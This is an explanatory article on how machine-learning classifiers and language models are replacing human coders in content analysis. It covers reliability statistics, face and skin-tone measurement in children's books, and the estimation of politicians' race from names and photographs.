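# Machine-Learning Classifiers in Place of Human Coders in Social-Science Measurement

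## Human coding and the classifiers that replace it

Content analysis is a set of methods for turning texts, pictures and broadcasts into data. A researcher writes down a set of categories, someone sorts the material into them, and the researcher counts and compares the results. Political scientists use it to find out how often candidates attack each other, and communication scholars use it to find out who appears in the news. For most of the method's history people did the sorting, often assistants whom the researcher had hired and trained. Researchers have also tried to sort material with computer programs since the 1960s, and in the past few years the programs have become good enough that many studies no longer need a person to look at each item.

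### Constructs, codebooks and coders

A construct is the concept a researcher wants to measure, such as hostility, partisanship or perceived race (the race an observer assigns to someone, which can differ from the race the person reports). Researchers cannot observe a construct directly. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, describe the usual way to turn a concept into a number, which they take from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The researcher starts with the many meanings of a word like "democracy", chooses one specific formulation for the study, and then devises a procedure for recognising it. The codebook is the written version of that procedure. It contains definitions, rules about what to include and exclude, and usually guidance for mixed cases. A coder is a person who applies the codebook to each item. Desai, Card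 and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, point out that these steps involve interpretive choices, which other researchers can dispute, whatever instrument does the coding.

In *Race and Poverty in America*, Gilens (1996) used human coders to study whether the press made poverty look like a mainly black problem. He collected all 182 stories on poverty that *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News and World Report* printed from 1988 through 1992, and found 635 poor people in the accompanying pictures. Coders labeled each person black, nonblack or not determinable. They could determine race for 560 people, of whom 62 percent were black, compared with 29 percent of poor Americans at the time.

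The third option let coders decline to guess and recorded how many people were hard to place. The black share would have been about 55 percent if all 75 undetermined cases had been nonblack, and about 66 percent if all had been black. Both figures are close to double the true share or more, so the finding holds however those people are classified.

### Checking one coder against another

A codebook is of little use if two people who follow it reach different answers. Researchers therefore have a second coder label some of the same items independently and call the degree of agreement intercoder reliability. Gilens had a second coder go over a random quarter of the magazine pictures and reported a reliability of .97. He explained in a footnote that he computed this figure on the percentage of people in each picture who were black, so two coders who both counted five black and five nonblack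 people would agree perfectly even if they had different individuals in mind. He thought such cases unlikely, and for his purpose he was probably right, but the same .97 would be weaker evidence of reliability in a study that needed each person's race.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two coders give the same label. It flatters coders whenever one category is rare, because two people who nearly always say "no" will agree most of the time whether or not they read carefully. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

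kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each read 100 posts and mark the hostile ones. Both mark the same 5 posts as hostile, each marks another 5 that the other does not, and they agree that the remaining 85 are not hostile. They therefore agree on 90 posts. Each coder marked 10 percent of the posts as hostile. If they had assigned labels at random at that rate, both would have said "hostile" on 1 percent of posts (0.1 × 0.1) and "not hostile" on 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each coder had marked 50 posts as hostile and they had still disagreed on 10, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

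The same pattern appears in real data. Nakamura and his co-authors had three coders label 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. In one study, where the category "commercial issues" was rare, pairs of coders agreed on 90 percent of texts on average, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two coders, was only 0.37.

Statisticians call this combination the kappa paradox, and they disagree about whether it is a fault in the statistic. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it also appears when one coder leans towards one category. Critics add that the chance correction assumes coders guess at random when unsure, which is not how people code. In the example above, though, the low kappa reflects real disagreement about hostile posts. Of the 15 posts that at least one coder called hostile, the two agreed on only 5. Anyone studying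 hostile posts has to work with those 15, so agreement on the other 85 is little help. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends computing agreement separately for each category, which seems sensible. Small samples also call for caution. If one coder had changed a single label, so that they shared 6 hostile posts instead of 5, kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.52.

Unclear codebooks often cause low agreement between coders. Across the 14 studies, alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric, where coders agreed about as often as they would by chance. For a task about whether texts concerned an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the same three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Familiarity may explain some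 of the gain, because the coders had already seen the texts. The coders were the paper's own authors, doctoral students who deliberately skipped the training and discussion that a coding team normally goes through, so a trained team would probably have started with higher agreement.

However, coders can agree with each other and still be wrong. A rule such as "count the word *freedom*" would produce perfect agreement but might have almost nothing to do with the construct. Looser instructions that leave room for judgement tend to get closer to the concept but produce more disagreement, so codebooks have to balance agreement against closeness to the concept.

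### From hand counts to language models

These worries date from the beginnings of content analysis. Franzosi, in *Content Analysis*, a collection of the method's founding documents, finds the term in print from 1940 and credits much of the early development to the political scientist Harold Lasswell, who directed a research division on wartime communications. Lasswell complained of "impressionism" among scholars who described newspapers and propaganda without stating their criteria or checking their judgements against anyone else's. His group recommended detailed rules, intensive training and routine reliability checks, and advised coders to avoid hidden meanings because those were a matter of interpretation. Bernard Berelson's 1952 textbook codified this approach in a definition that students still meet, the "objective, systematic, and quantitative description of the manifest content of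 communication". By 1975 one group of researchers was describing the coder as an instrument of measurement, which made it easier to imagine later replacing coders with a different instrument.

Manual coding was slow and expensive, so from the start researchers coded only samples. Images were even harder to code. In *Image as Data*, Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld attribute the small number of images in older studies to the cost of human coders and their differing readings of the same image.

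A classifier is an algorithm that does the coder's job of assigning items to categories. Researchers have used three kinds.

In a fixed-rule classifier, the researcher writes a list of words for each category, and the program looks for them. The best-known early example is the General Inquirer, which Philip Stone and his associates developed in the early 1960s. One of its dictionaries, as Evans explains in *Computer Environments for Content Analysis*, assigned "money", "resource", "industry" and "economy" to the category "wealth" and counted any occurrence of these words as a sign of concern with wealth. Anyone can read such a rule and rerun it, but the program ignores the sentence around each word. A hostility list containing "scum" would catch "nobody is scum for voting the other way" and miss "I hope you choke on your ballot". Evans, writing around 2000, reported that few researchers had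 ever used the program, and expected that people would have to do any coding sensitive to meaning for the foreseeable future.

To train a classifier on human-labelled examples, coders first apply the codebook to part of the material, perhaps a few thousand posts. An algorithm then adjusts the classifier until its output matches their labels as closely as possible, and the researcher runs it on everything else. The classifier learns only from the examples, not from the codebook, so the coders' habits, including bad ones, carry over into the labels for the whole collection. Image classifiers of this kind became practical after 2012, when neural networks that learn which visual features matter replaced systems whose features researchers had specified by hand.

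**Language models given a prompt** are the newest kind of classifier. A language model is a large model trained on text, and it can label an item from a written instruction, called a prompt. The researcher can put the codebook itself into the prompt and needs no labelled examples. Until recently this method was still rare in the leading journals. Desai and her co-authors went through 2,143 papers published between 2022 and late 2025 in eight flagship social science journals and found 27 that used a language model to produce measurements. Those papers covered 50 separate tasks, of which 47 were coding tasks. In 29 of the 50, the researchers gave no definition of the concept and only named it with a word or short phrase. A human coder would probably have asked what the concept meant, but a language model returns a label anyway, relying on what it learned in training in place of a definition.

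Methodologists have had to revise their views quickly. In 2013 the political scientists Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart wrote, in what became a standard review, that automated methods "will never replace careful and close reading of texts". But in the replication of 14 studies, 13 language models used the same codebooks as the three human coders, and all but the oldest model agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another.

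### Counting a classifier's errors

Researchers test a classifier by comparing its labels with those that people gave to a subset of the items, the human-coded sample. In an invented sample of 1,000 posts, for example, coders marked 100 as hostile.

| | Coders: hostile | Coders: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: hostile** | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| **Classifier: not hostile** | 20 | 860 | 880 |
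| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the items the classifier puts in a category that belong there. The classifier marked 120 posts as hostile and 80 of them were, so its precision is 67 percent. Recall is the share of the items belonging in the category that the classifier finds. It found 80 of the 100 hostile posts, so its recall is 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of the items outside the category that the classifier wrongly puts in it. It marked 40 of the 900 non-hostile posts as hostile, so its false-positive rate is 4.4 percent.

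The classifier and the coders gave the same label to 94 percent of posts, but a program that marked every post "not hostile" would agree with the coders on 90 percent and find none of the hostile posts. The classifier labels 12 percent of posts hostile, compared with the coders' 10 percent, because its false alarms outnumber its misses.

Precision also depends on how common the category is in the material. Suppose a researcher applies the same classifier to a forum where only 2 percent of posts are hostile, and its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Out of 1,000 posts, it would find 16 of the 20 hostile ones and wrongly flag about 44 of the other 980. Precision would fall to roughly 27 percent, so nearly three in four flagged posts would not be hostile. A precision figure from one collection is therefore of little use for judging another unless the reader knows how common the category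 is in each.

All three measures treat the human labels as correct. Kappa lets researchers treat the classifier as just another coder, and on this table the classifier's kappa with the human labels is 0.69. Researchers disagree about which approach is right. *Introducing HALC* (2025), a paper on building coding prompts, takes human coding as the starting point for any computational extension of content analysis. It also quotes Petter Törnberg, who has argued that "human coders should not be considered ground truth" because a language model's reading may be the better one. The replication of the 14 studies gives Törnberg some support. On the more reliable tasks, the language models matched the third coder about 89 percent of the time when the other two coders agreed on a text, and about 66 percent when they disagreed. Much of what looks like machine error is therefore on texts that people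 also disagree about. But even when the two coders agreed, the models disagreed with the third about one time in nine, and the table does not show whether the person or the model was wrong.

Meanwhile, cost is no longer much of an obstacle to coding. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 models on short posts about academic research and found that several of the best could code 50,000 posts for a few dollars and agree with the reference labels 97 to 99 percent of the time. Those labels came from three stronger models, and Haman kept only posts on which all three agreed, so the test left out the borderline cases that divide coders. Haman concludes that the hard part of large-scale coding is moving from labour to validation, so someone still has to read enough of the posts to judge how accurate the labels are.

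## Turning a picture into race, gender and skin-tone data

Gilens's coders could see at once who was in a magazine photograph. To produce the same kind of label, a program has to find each face on the page, separate the skin from the hair, eyes and background, reduce the skin's many colours to one number, and predict the race, gender and age that a viewer would see. Each step uses the output of the one before, so a face that the program misses at the start is missing from every later measure.

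In *What We Teach About Race and Gender* (2021, final version 2023), Adukia, Eble and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind to measure who appears in American children's books. They digitised 1,130 books (162,872 pages) that had won or come close to winning one of 19 awards since the 1920s. Most of their comparisons are between two collections. The Mainstream collection holds books honoured by the Newbery and Caldecott medals, the two oldest American awards for children's books, which reward writing and illustration in general. The Diversity collection comes from 17 awards for books about particular groups, such as the Coretta Scott King Award for African American writers.

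### Finding the faces

For *Measuring Representation of Race, Gender, and Age in Children's Books* (2022), Szasz, Harrison and colleagues trained their own face detector. Most ready-made detectors are trained on photographs, but 84.2 percent of a random sample of faces in the books they studied were drawings. They drew boxes by hand around 5,403 faces on 1,963 pages of Newbery and Caldecott books, then used these examples to fine-tune a Google image model already trained on other pictures.

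They held back some of the hand-drawn boxes for testing and counted a detected face as correct if the area its box shared with a hand-drawn one was at least half of the two boxes' combined area. Precision was 93.4 percent and recall 76.8 percent. The detector found just over 54,000 faces in the whole collection. If it performed as well there as in the test, about 50,000 of these were real faces, and it missed roughly another 15,000.

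That was still a large improvement on Google's standard commercial detector, which found 2,957 faces in the Newbery and Caldecott books, compared with 22,198 for the team's detector.

The test depends on what the labellers accepted as a face. They tried to look at each page as a child would, skipped faces too indistinct to notice, and included some animals with human features. A team that kept the blurred faces in a crowd or left out the animals would have reported a different recall for the same detector. All the training faces came from the Mainstream collection, but about two thirds of the faces whose skin colour the team measured came from Diversity books, where the detector may find a larger or smaller share of the faces.

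### From skin to one number

To isolate the skin, a neural network locates the edge of the face, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the program outlines the facial region. A second model then decides whether each pixel is skin, taking neighbouring pixels into account. Adukia and colleagues report in their online appendix that this gave a usable result for 81 percent of the detected faces. About 10,000 faces therefore have no skin colour in the data, and they are probably not spread evenly across illustrators, because the method fails more often on some drawing styles than others.

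Even a plainly drawn face contains many shades, so the program sorts the skin pixels into five groups using k-means clustering. This method starts with five provisional colours, assigns each pixel to the nearest one, moves each colour to the average of its pixels, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The team discarded the two smallest groups, which tended to hold shadows, highlights and stray bits of hair or background. It averaged the other three, giving more weight to groups with more pixels.

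Before averaging, the program converts the colours from red, green and blue values into a system called L\*a\*b\*, in which equal numerical differences look roughly equal to the eye. L\* is the lightness part of this system and runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. For all but the darkest colours it is

L\* = 116 × Y^(1/3) − 16

where Y is the light a colour reflects as a share of what pure white reflects. A surface that reflects 18 percent of the light has an L\* of about 50, so it looks halfway between black and white. The team called the measure "perceptual tint", because it did not want the name of the scale to treat lightness as the standard.

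The choice of how many groups to keep can change the result. Take an invented drawing in which the five groups cover 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the skin and have L\* values of 60, 52, 30, 72 and 85. The third group is the shadow of a hat. The team's rule keeps the three largest groups and gives (30 × 60 + 25 × 52 + 20 × 30) / 75, or 49.3. Keeping only the two largest would give 56.4, and keeping all five would give 56.3. In a comparison of thousands of faces, such shifts mostly cancel out unless heavy shading is more common in one set of books than in the other. Adukia and colleagues consider skin colour easier to verify than race because the computer reads each pixel directly, but the reading also depends on the ink, the scan and choices such as how many groups to keep.

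Children's books also contain black-and-white pictures and blue monsters, so the team sorted the faces into three types: monochrome, human skin colour and non-human skin colour. A face counted as monochrome if its red, green and blue values were close together, meaning their standard deviation fell below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the team labelled 2,836 faces by hand and tried every whole number from 0 to 100. The best cut-off agreed with the hand labels 82.9 percent of the time. Among the remaining faces, skin counted as human if red was at least as high as green and green at least as high as blue. This rule was right 82.1 percent of the time.

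Both rules can misclassify dark faces. The standard deviation shrinks as a colour darkens. A tan with values of 200, 150 and 120 has a standard deviation of 33, and the same tan at a quarter of the brightness has one of about 8. A single cut-off is therefore more likely to classify a dark brown face as monochrome. Adukia and colleagues note that the second rule may also undercount darker faces, because some browns do not follow the expected order of red, green and blue. They found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison of collections on monochrome faces and on faces with unusual colours, so the sorting is unlikely to have produced their main result on skin tone.

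### Predicting race, gender and age

For the last stage, the team trained a classifier on UTKFace, a public set of more than 20,000 photographs labeled by race, gender and age. The classifier gives each face a probability for every category. The team assigned the race with the highest probability (Asian, Black, White, or "Latinx + Others"), labeled a face female if the probability of female exceeded 50 percent, and merged five age groups into child and adult. On photographs not used in training, the classifier had a precision of 90.6 percent and a recall of 89.0 percent.

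Those figures are weak evidence of accuracy on drawings. For a better test, Szasz and colleagues had three research assistants label 980 faces from the books, with "unsure" as an option, and gave each face the most common of its three labels. They tested several classifiers against these labels on 280 of the faces. The table gives the percentage of faces each classifier labeled correctly. For comparison, the fourth column gives the score a program would get on all 980 faces by always choosing the most common label. The last column is Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders.

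| | Trained on UTKFace (used in the books study) | Trained on FairFace | Trained on 700 book faces | Always the commonest label | Agreement among the three labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 44.4 | 40.5 | 54.3 | 38 | 0.60 |
| **Gender** | 65.2 | 66.8 | 53.6 | 46 | 0.75 |
| **Child or adult** | 66.1 | 73.4 | 71.8 | 60 | 0.66 |
| **Five age groups** | 29.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 | 46 | 0.52 |

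On race, the classifier in the books study did only slightly better than a program that called every face white. On the five age groups, it did worse than a program that called every face an adult, largely because it labelled too many people as old, and merging the groups hid most of that problem. Some of the low scores may understate its accuracy. The labellers were unsure of the race of 161 of the 980 faces, and a classifier trained on UTKFace cannot answer "unsure". If all such faces counted as errors, even a perfect classifier would have scored only about 84 percent on race. The labellers also disagreed with one another fairly often, as the kappas show, but 44 percent is still far below 90.

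FairFace, the second classifier in the table, was trained on a collection of face photographs that is also called FairFace. Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo assembled the collection because older ones consisted mostly of white faces, and classifiers trained on them made more mistakes on everyone else. It contains 108,501 photographs, with roughly equal numbers from seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. At least three paid workers judged each photograph, so the labels record perceived race.

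Most studies merge FairFace's seven groups into four or so to match a census or another classifier, but not all in the same way. Szasz and colleagues used Asian, Black, White and "Latinx + Others", which included Middle Eastern people. Political scientists who used FairFace on American officials counted Middle Eastern faces as White. If FairFace gives a face a probability of 40 percent for Latino, 35 percent for White and 25 percent for Middle Eastern, the face is Latino under the original seven groups, "Latinx + Others" under the first merger, with 65 percent, and White under the second, with 60 percent. Merging also undoes the balance of the training photographs, since three of the seven original groups become Asian.

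### What the books study found

Adukia and colleagues found that faces in the Diversity books were on average 10.4 points darker on the L\* scale than faces in the Mainstream books, after adjusting for the decade and for each face's predicted age and gender. This is the best supported of the image findings because it depends on the detector and the skin measurement, but hardly at all on the weak classifier at the end of the pipeline. Skin tones in the two collections still overlap a great deal, and collection, age, gender and decade together explained only about 5 percent of the variation in skin tone.

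Children's faces were 5.8 points lighter than adults', and the gap appeared in both collections. The team found no biological reason for it and suggested that illustrators may use brightness to convey innocence. The team also noted that the classifier, which decided which faces were children, may have learned to treat light skin as a sign of youth, and this would explain some of the gap. A simple check would be to compare the skin tones of children and adults among the 980 faces whose ages the research assistants had judged by eye.

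In the published article (2023), the team also reported that characters in the influential books had lighter skin than those in other books, even within the same race. That comparison relies on the race labels, and the weak classifier could distort it because its precision would be lower in a collection with fewer Black characters. Suppose that it recognises 60 percent of Black characters and wrongly labels 5 percent of everyone else as Black. In a collection where 10 percent of characters are Black, 43 percent of the faces labelled Black would be mistakes, compared with 11 percent in a collection where 40 percent are Black. The mislabelled faces are probably lighter, so the faces labelled Black would look lighter on average in the first collection even if illustrators had drawn Black characters the same way in both.

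The best-known finding on gender is that women and girls appeared more often in the pictures than in the text. In the Mainstream books, between 39 and 51 percent of faces were female, depending on the decade. In every collection except the one honouring books about women and girls, only 34 to 45 percent of gendered words (pronouns, names and words such as "queen") were female. The word counts are more reliable than the face counts. The program that guessed gender from first names was right for 96 percent of the famous people in the team's test, but a face classifier that often errs in both directions pushes the measured share of each gender towards one half. If 30 percent of characters were female and the classifier got 65 percent of each gender right, it would label 44 percent of them female. Female characters may therefore be less common in the pictures than the study suggests.

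The claim that Black and Latinx people appear less often than their share of the population would predict rests mainly on human coding. A program picked out the names of 2,697 famous people from the text, and members of the team assigned each one a race by hand. More than 90 percent of the famous people in the Mainstream books were white. Black people's share rose over the decades.

### What the scale made possible

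To estimate the cost of doing all this by hand, the team hand-coded 30 stories and poems in a school reader from 1987. The 400 pages took about 40 hours, or six minutes a page. At that rate, the full collection would have taken over 16,000 hours and cost between $244,000 and $326,000. Earlier researchers who coded children's books by hand usually studied a few dozen books, or looked only at covers and main characters.

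A random sample of 1,000 faces gives the overall female share to within about 3 percentage points, so a researcher who wanted only that figure would not need 54,000. But the Mainstream books span ten decades, and 1,000 faces spread evenly over them leave 100 for each, with a margin of about 10 points either way. That sample could not have traced the changes in the female share, which moved between 39 and 51 percent over the century. Comparisons by race, gender and collection at once would need far more faces. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the classifier's mistakes.

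Full coverage also gave every book its own scores. The team matched these scores with purchase records and found that people tended to buy books whose characters shared their identities. Manually coding a sample of pages would have described the collection but left most books without data.

The pipeline still needed a good deal of human work. People drew boxes around 5,403 faces, labelled 980 faces three times each, judged the skin type of 2,836 and assigned a race to 2,697 famous names. The team also noticed that the labellers' own identities affected how they classified the race of pictured characters, which was one reason it measured skin colour as well as race.

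### Adding surnames to photographs

Photographs of politicians are easier material than drawings, and political scientists have a practical reason to code them. Studies of descriptive representation, which is how far officials resemble the people they represent, need the race of thousands of local politicians, and public records rarely give it. Researchers have mostly guessed it from names and places. The American census reports how people with each common surname describe their race. A method known as BISG (Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding) combines this with the racial make-up of the area where a person lives:

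P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose that 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and that a neighbourhood has four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that a resident with that surname is Black is 1.6 / 2.2, or 73 percent. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames do not vary by place.

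Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and the racial makeup of their neighbourhood, works reasonably well for ordinary residents but badly for politicians, who may not resemble their neighbours. *Measuring Descriptive Representation at Scale* (Lee and Velez, 2025) gives the example of Ferguson, Missouri, where 67 percent of the population was Black. BISG classified 36 percent of the candidates in local elections there as Black, but only 5 percent were. A researcher using these estimates to study whether Black residents were well represented would have partly assumed the answer.

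Lee and Velez therefore left location out and combined surnames with photographs. They had a database of more than 16,000 mayors and city councillors from over 800 cities, with each person's race taken from official lists, news reports and paid workers. They searched the web for each official's name, took the five most recent pictures, and used FairFace to estimate race from each face. They did not check that the pictures showed the official. When a picture showed someone else with the same name, that person's face served as a clue to the official's race. They then fitted a simple statistical model to 70 percent of the officials to decide how much weight to give the surname and the pictures. The results for the other 4,976 officials are below.

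| Method | All officials misclassified | Black officials missed | Hispanic officials missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surname only** | 18.1% | 90.4% | 13.6% |
| **Surname and location (BISG)** | 15.5% | 50.4% | 11.3% |
| **Full name and location** | 14.6% | 39.8% | 11.8% |
| **Photographs only (FairFace)** | 18.8% | 42.8% | 90.9% |
| **Photographs and surname** | 11.2% | 37.0% | 14.2% |

Names and photographs make up for each other's weaknesses. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so names don't distinguish them well. FairFace, which uses photographs, classified most Hispanic officials as white. Balancing the training photographs does not help much with this, because Hispanic people can look white, Black or neither.

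The combined method still missed 37 percent of Black officials. In the test group it would have labelled about 570 officials as Black when there were 736. Its overall error rate was 11.2 percent, compared with 27 percent for calling every official white. Lee and Velez also report a "classification success" of 0.93 or more for every group. This is the area under a curve, which means that a randomly chosen Black official, for example, gets a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen official of another race at least 93 percent of the time. It could be mistaken for the method's overall accuracy, which was 88.8 percent.

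Lee and Velez next used each set of labels to estimate how much a larger Black population helps Black candidates win office. With the recorded race of each official, raising a city's Black share from 1 to 42 percent raised the chance that an official was Black by 32 percentage points. The estimate was 48 points with BISG, 2 with surnames alone and 22 with the combined method. The method that used full names and location came closer, at 38. For Hispanic officials, the combined method was almost exactly right and both location methods were too high. The combined method avoids the bias that comes from using location, but it introduces another by missing a third of Black officials.

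The combined method also mixes two meanings of race. The census surname figures reflect how people describe themselves, while FairFace learned from the judgements of strangers. Representative Hakeem Jeffries and Senator Tim Scott, both Black, come out as white by surname and Black by photograph. For studies of how voters see politicians, the photograph is probably the better guide. Studies of whether legislators act for their own groups require data on how the legislators see themselves, and Lee and Velez warn that their method may not suit such studies. Self-description can also vary with the setting. Nikki Haley, a former governor of South Carolina, gave her race as white on a voter registration form in 2001 but publicly identifies as Asian or Indian American.

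## Whether a machine coder is more objective than a person

Researchers who replace human coders with a classifier often say that the machine is more objective. The word has at least four meanings, and a method can be objective in one sense but not another. It can mean that the result does not depend on who does the coding, so that a white coder and a Black coder would record the same skin tone for the same person. It can mean that the same rule applies to every face. It can mean that every researcher who repeats the procedure gets the same answer. It can also mean that the answer is true. A method can be objective in the first three senses and still give wrong answers, like a bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy for everyone.

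Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, make the usual case for machines. They write that an automated rating of skin tone is the same on every run, can be repeated by other research groups, and costs less than a human rating. None of these advantages is about accuracy. Skin tone is a good attribute for testing whether machines are more objective, because an instrument held against the skin can measure its colour, and researchers can compare both human and automated ratings with that measurement.

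### How people rate skin tone

Many American surveys have used the Massey-Martin scale, a picture of ten hands numbered from lightest to darkest. Interviewers memorise the picture, then pick a number for each respondent's skin colour from memory.

Interviewers' ratings of skin color depend partly on their own race. In two national surveys, the General Social Survey and the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, white interviewers were about three times as likely as African American interviewers to classify an African American respondent as dark. Interviewers tend to work in particular areas, so some of this gap could come from white interviewers meeting darker people. Abrajano, Elmendorf and Quinn, in *Measuring Perceived Skin Color*, removed that possibility by asking 443 Black and 457 white Americans to rate photographs drawn at random from the same collection. White raters scored the Black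 faces about half a point darker on a ten-point scale than Black raters did, and the white faces about a fifth of a point darker.

The experiment also tested whether raters judged skin tone consistently from one face to the next. Each person rated 24 faces. The first five were all white for some raters and all Black for others, and more faces of the same race appeared later. Raters who started with white faces scored the remaining faces about half a point darker. The same effect could distort surveys, because interviewers usually work through one neighbourhood at a time. In a mostly white area, they often meet a Black respondent straight after several white people and may record a darker tone. A researcher could then mistake an effect of the neighbourhood for an effect of skin colour. Showing the palette on the screen beside each photograph did not reduce either effect.

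Repeat interviews give worse results. The General Social Survey rated some of the same people in 2012 and 2014. Abrajano and her co-authors cite an intraclass correlation of 0.45 for Black respondents and 0.08 for Latino respondents. This statistic is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between the people rated. Among respondents who had different interviewers in the two years, it was 0.28 for Black respondents and 0.003 for Latino respondents, so a Latino respondent's earlier rating was almost no use in predicting the later one. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, even interviewers who rated the same Black or Latino respondent twice, two months apart, gave the same score less than 35 percent of the time.

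People rate skin colour much more consistently in a laboratory than in surveys. Gordon, Branigan and colleagues, in *Measuring Skin Color*, asked students, staff and 459 adults online to rate 40 photographs with the palette in view, and the intraclass correlation for a single rating was between 0.83 and 0.91. They attribute the poor survey results partly to interviewers rating from a memorised scale, in changing light and after a long conversation.

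The choice of photographs also raised the intraclass correlation. Gordon's team picked them to cover the full range of skin tones, and the correlation rises when the people rated differ more. If the variance from raters' disagreements is 0.8 and the variance between the people rated is 5, the correlation is 5 / 5.8, or 0.86. If the variance between the people is only 1, the correlation is 1 / 1.8, or 0.56, although the raters are just as careful. Agreement in the laboratory was lower for photographs of white people, whose skin tones varied least. Krishnapriya and her co-authors had three people sort police-style photographs of African American men into six skin types, and all three agreed on only 36 percent of one set and 31 percent of another. Example faces did not improve agreement, and correcting the colours of the photographs improved it only slightly.

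Most disagreements about skin tone are small. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators followed a ten-page protocol that forbade them to infer skin tone from race. On a ten-tone scale, they chose the same tone 38.8 percent of the time and were within one tone of each other 88 percent of the time. Small disagreements may do little harm to a study's conclusions. *The impact of interviewer effects on skin color assessment* (Cernat, Sakshaug and Castillo, 2019) traced about 20 percent of the variation in ratings in the AmericasBarometer, a multi-country survey, to interviewers, but correcting for this changed the regression results only slightly.

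### What cameras and raters each get wrong

Raters who agree with one another may all share a bias. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, could check this because they had measured the skin of the people in their photographs with a calibrated colour meter. They photographed eight people, four Black and four white, with three cameras on the same day, and 1,523 raters matched the faces to colours on one of two ten-colour scales. One was the Monk scale, which many technology researchers use, and the other was the colorimetric scale, which the team built from 2,517 meter readings.

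Two of the Black subjects had about the same measured lightness as two of the white subjects, but Asian, Black, Hispanic and white raters all scored the white person in each pair as lighter. Cook's team converted this gap, and the effects of the rater's race and the camera, into points of L\*. On that scale, the skin of the volunteers they measured ranged from about 30 to 70.

| Difference compared | Raters, colorimetric scale | Raters, Monk scale | Lightness read from the image |
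|---|---|---|---|
| **Black or white subject, same measured skin** | 13 | 18 | No comparable gap |
| **Black or white rater** | 2 | 3 | Does not apply |
| **Camera giving the darkest or lightest images** | 6 | 5 | 23 |

Eight faces are too few to estimate the race gap precisely, but the gap appeared with every camera and among raters of every race. It was about six times as large as the gap between Black and white raters, so recruiting a more varied group of raters would remove little of it. About 250 people rated each image on each scale, so no single rater had much effect on the average, but the average was still far from the meter reading.

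A program that reads lightness from the image does not have this problem, but it applies one rule to every picture, and the same person came out 23 points lighter or darker depending on the camera. Human coders largely corrected for exposure, presumably by using the rest of the picture to judge the light.

Which error does more damage depends on the study. Random differences between cameras average out over thousands of photographs, but the raters' race gap does not. If a researcher compares sitting mayors, who have studio portraits, with challengers, who post indoor snapshots, however, the difference in lighting could look like a difference in skin tone, and more photographs would not help. Human raters might be the better choice here, especially if the candidates are all of the same race, because the race gap would then affect them all alike.

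A program can also correct for exposure if the picture contains something of known colour. The photographs Krishnapriya's team used had a standard grey background, which should measure 119 on the 0 to 255 scale of a digital image. If it measures 140, the program multiplies every pixel value by 119/140, or 0.85. Snapshots and news photographs rarely contain such a reference.

Even with perfect photographs, someone has to choose the rule. Krishnapriya and her co-authors did not use L\* alone but the individual typology angle, which combines lightness with b\*, a measure of yellowness:

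angle = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180 / π

A higher angle means lighter skin. A face with an L\* of 60 and a b\* of 20 has an angle of 27 degrees, and a face with an L\* of 58 and a b\* of 10 has an angle of 39 degrees. The second face is darker by L\* but lighter by the angle. The team also replaced the published cut-offs between skin types with its own. Another researcher would have to make the same choices to get the same answers.

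### Colour meters and a new survey scale

A handheld meter measures skin color without a camera by shining its own light on the skin and recording what is reflected. In *Best Practices for Measuring Skin Color in Surveys*, Gordon, Branigan and colleagues (2024) tested three meters on 102 students: a laboratory-grade instrument that cost about $14,000 and two others that cost about $1,200 and $349. When staff took a second reading of the same cheek, the intraclass correlations for lightness were 1.00, 0.95 and 0.98. Redness readings depended much more on the settings, such as the width of the opening for the light. Only three of the students were Black, so the test provides little evidence about darker skin.

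Different meters can still give different readings. In the group's earlier study, two meters ranked people almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95, but one read about 6 points lower than the other. Researchers can pool readings from different meters only after adjusting for such gaps. Meters also work only when the person is present, so researchers can't use them for archives, news photographs or online surveys.

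Online answers are one reason why the General Social Survey has been changing how it measures skin tone. In 2022, when many people took part online, it obtained a rating for only 47 percent of respondents. The Massey-Martin scale was also a problem, because interviewers placed between a third and a half of all respondents in its lightest category. *Implementing the PERLA Skin Tone Scale in the GSS* (Wells 2026) describes the replacement, an eleven-colour palette that the Project on Ethnicity and Race in Latin America had developed. Staff found two versions of the palette on two university websites, with different light tones. The sociologist Edward Telles, who led the project, confirmed which was official but could not say whether the other was an early draft or a mistake. The survey used the official palette in 2024 and added the lightest colour from the unofficial one, because the official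 version would probably still have put too many people in one category.

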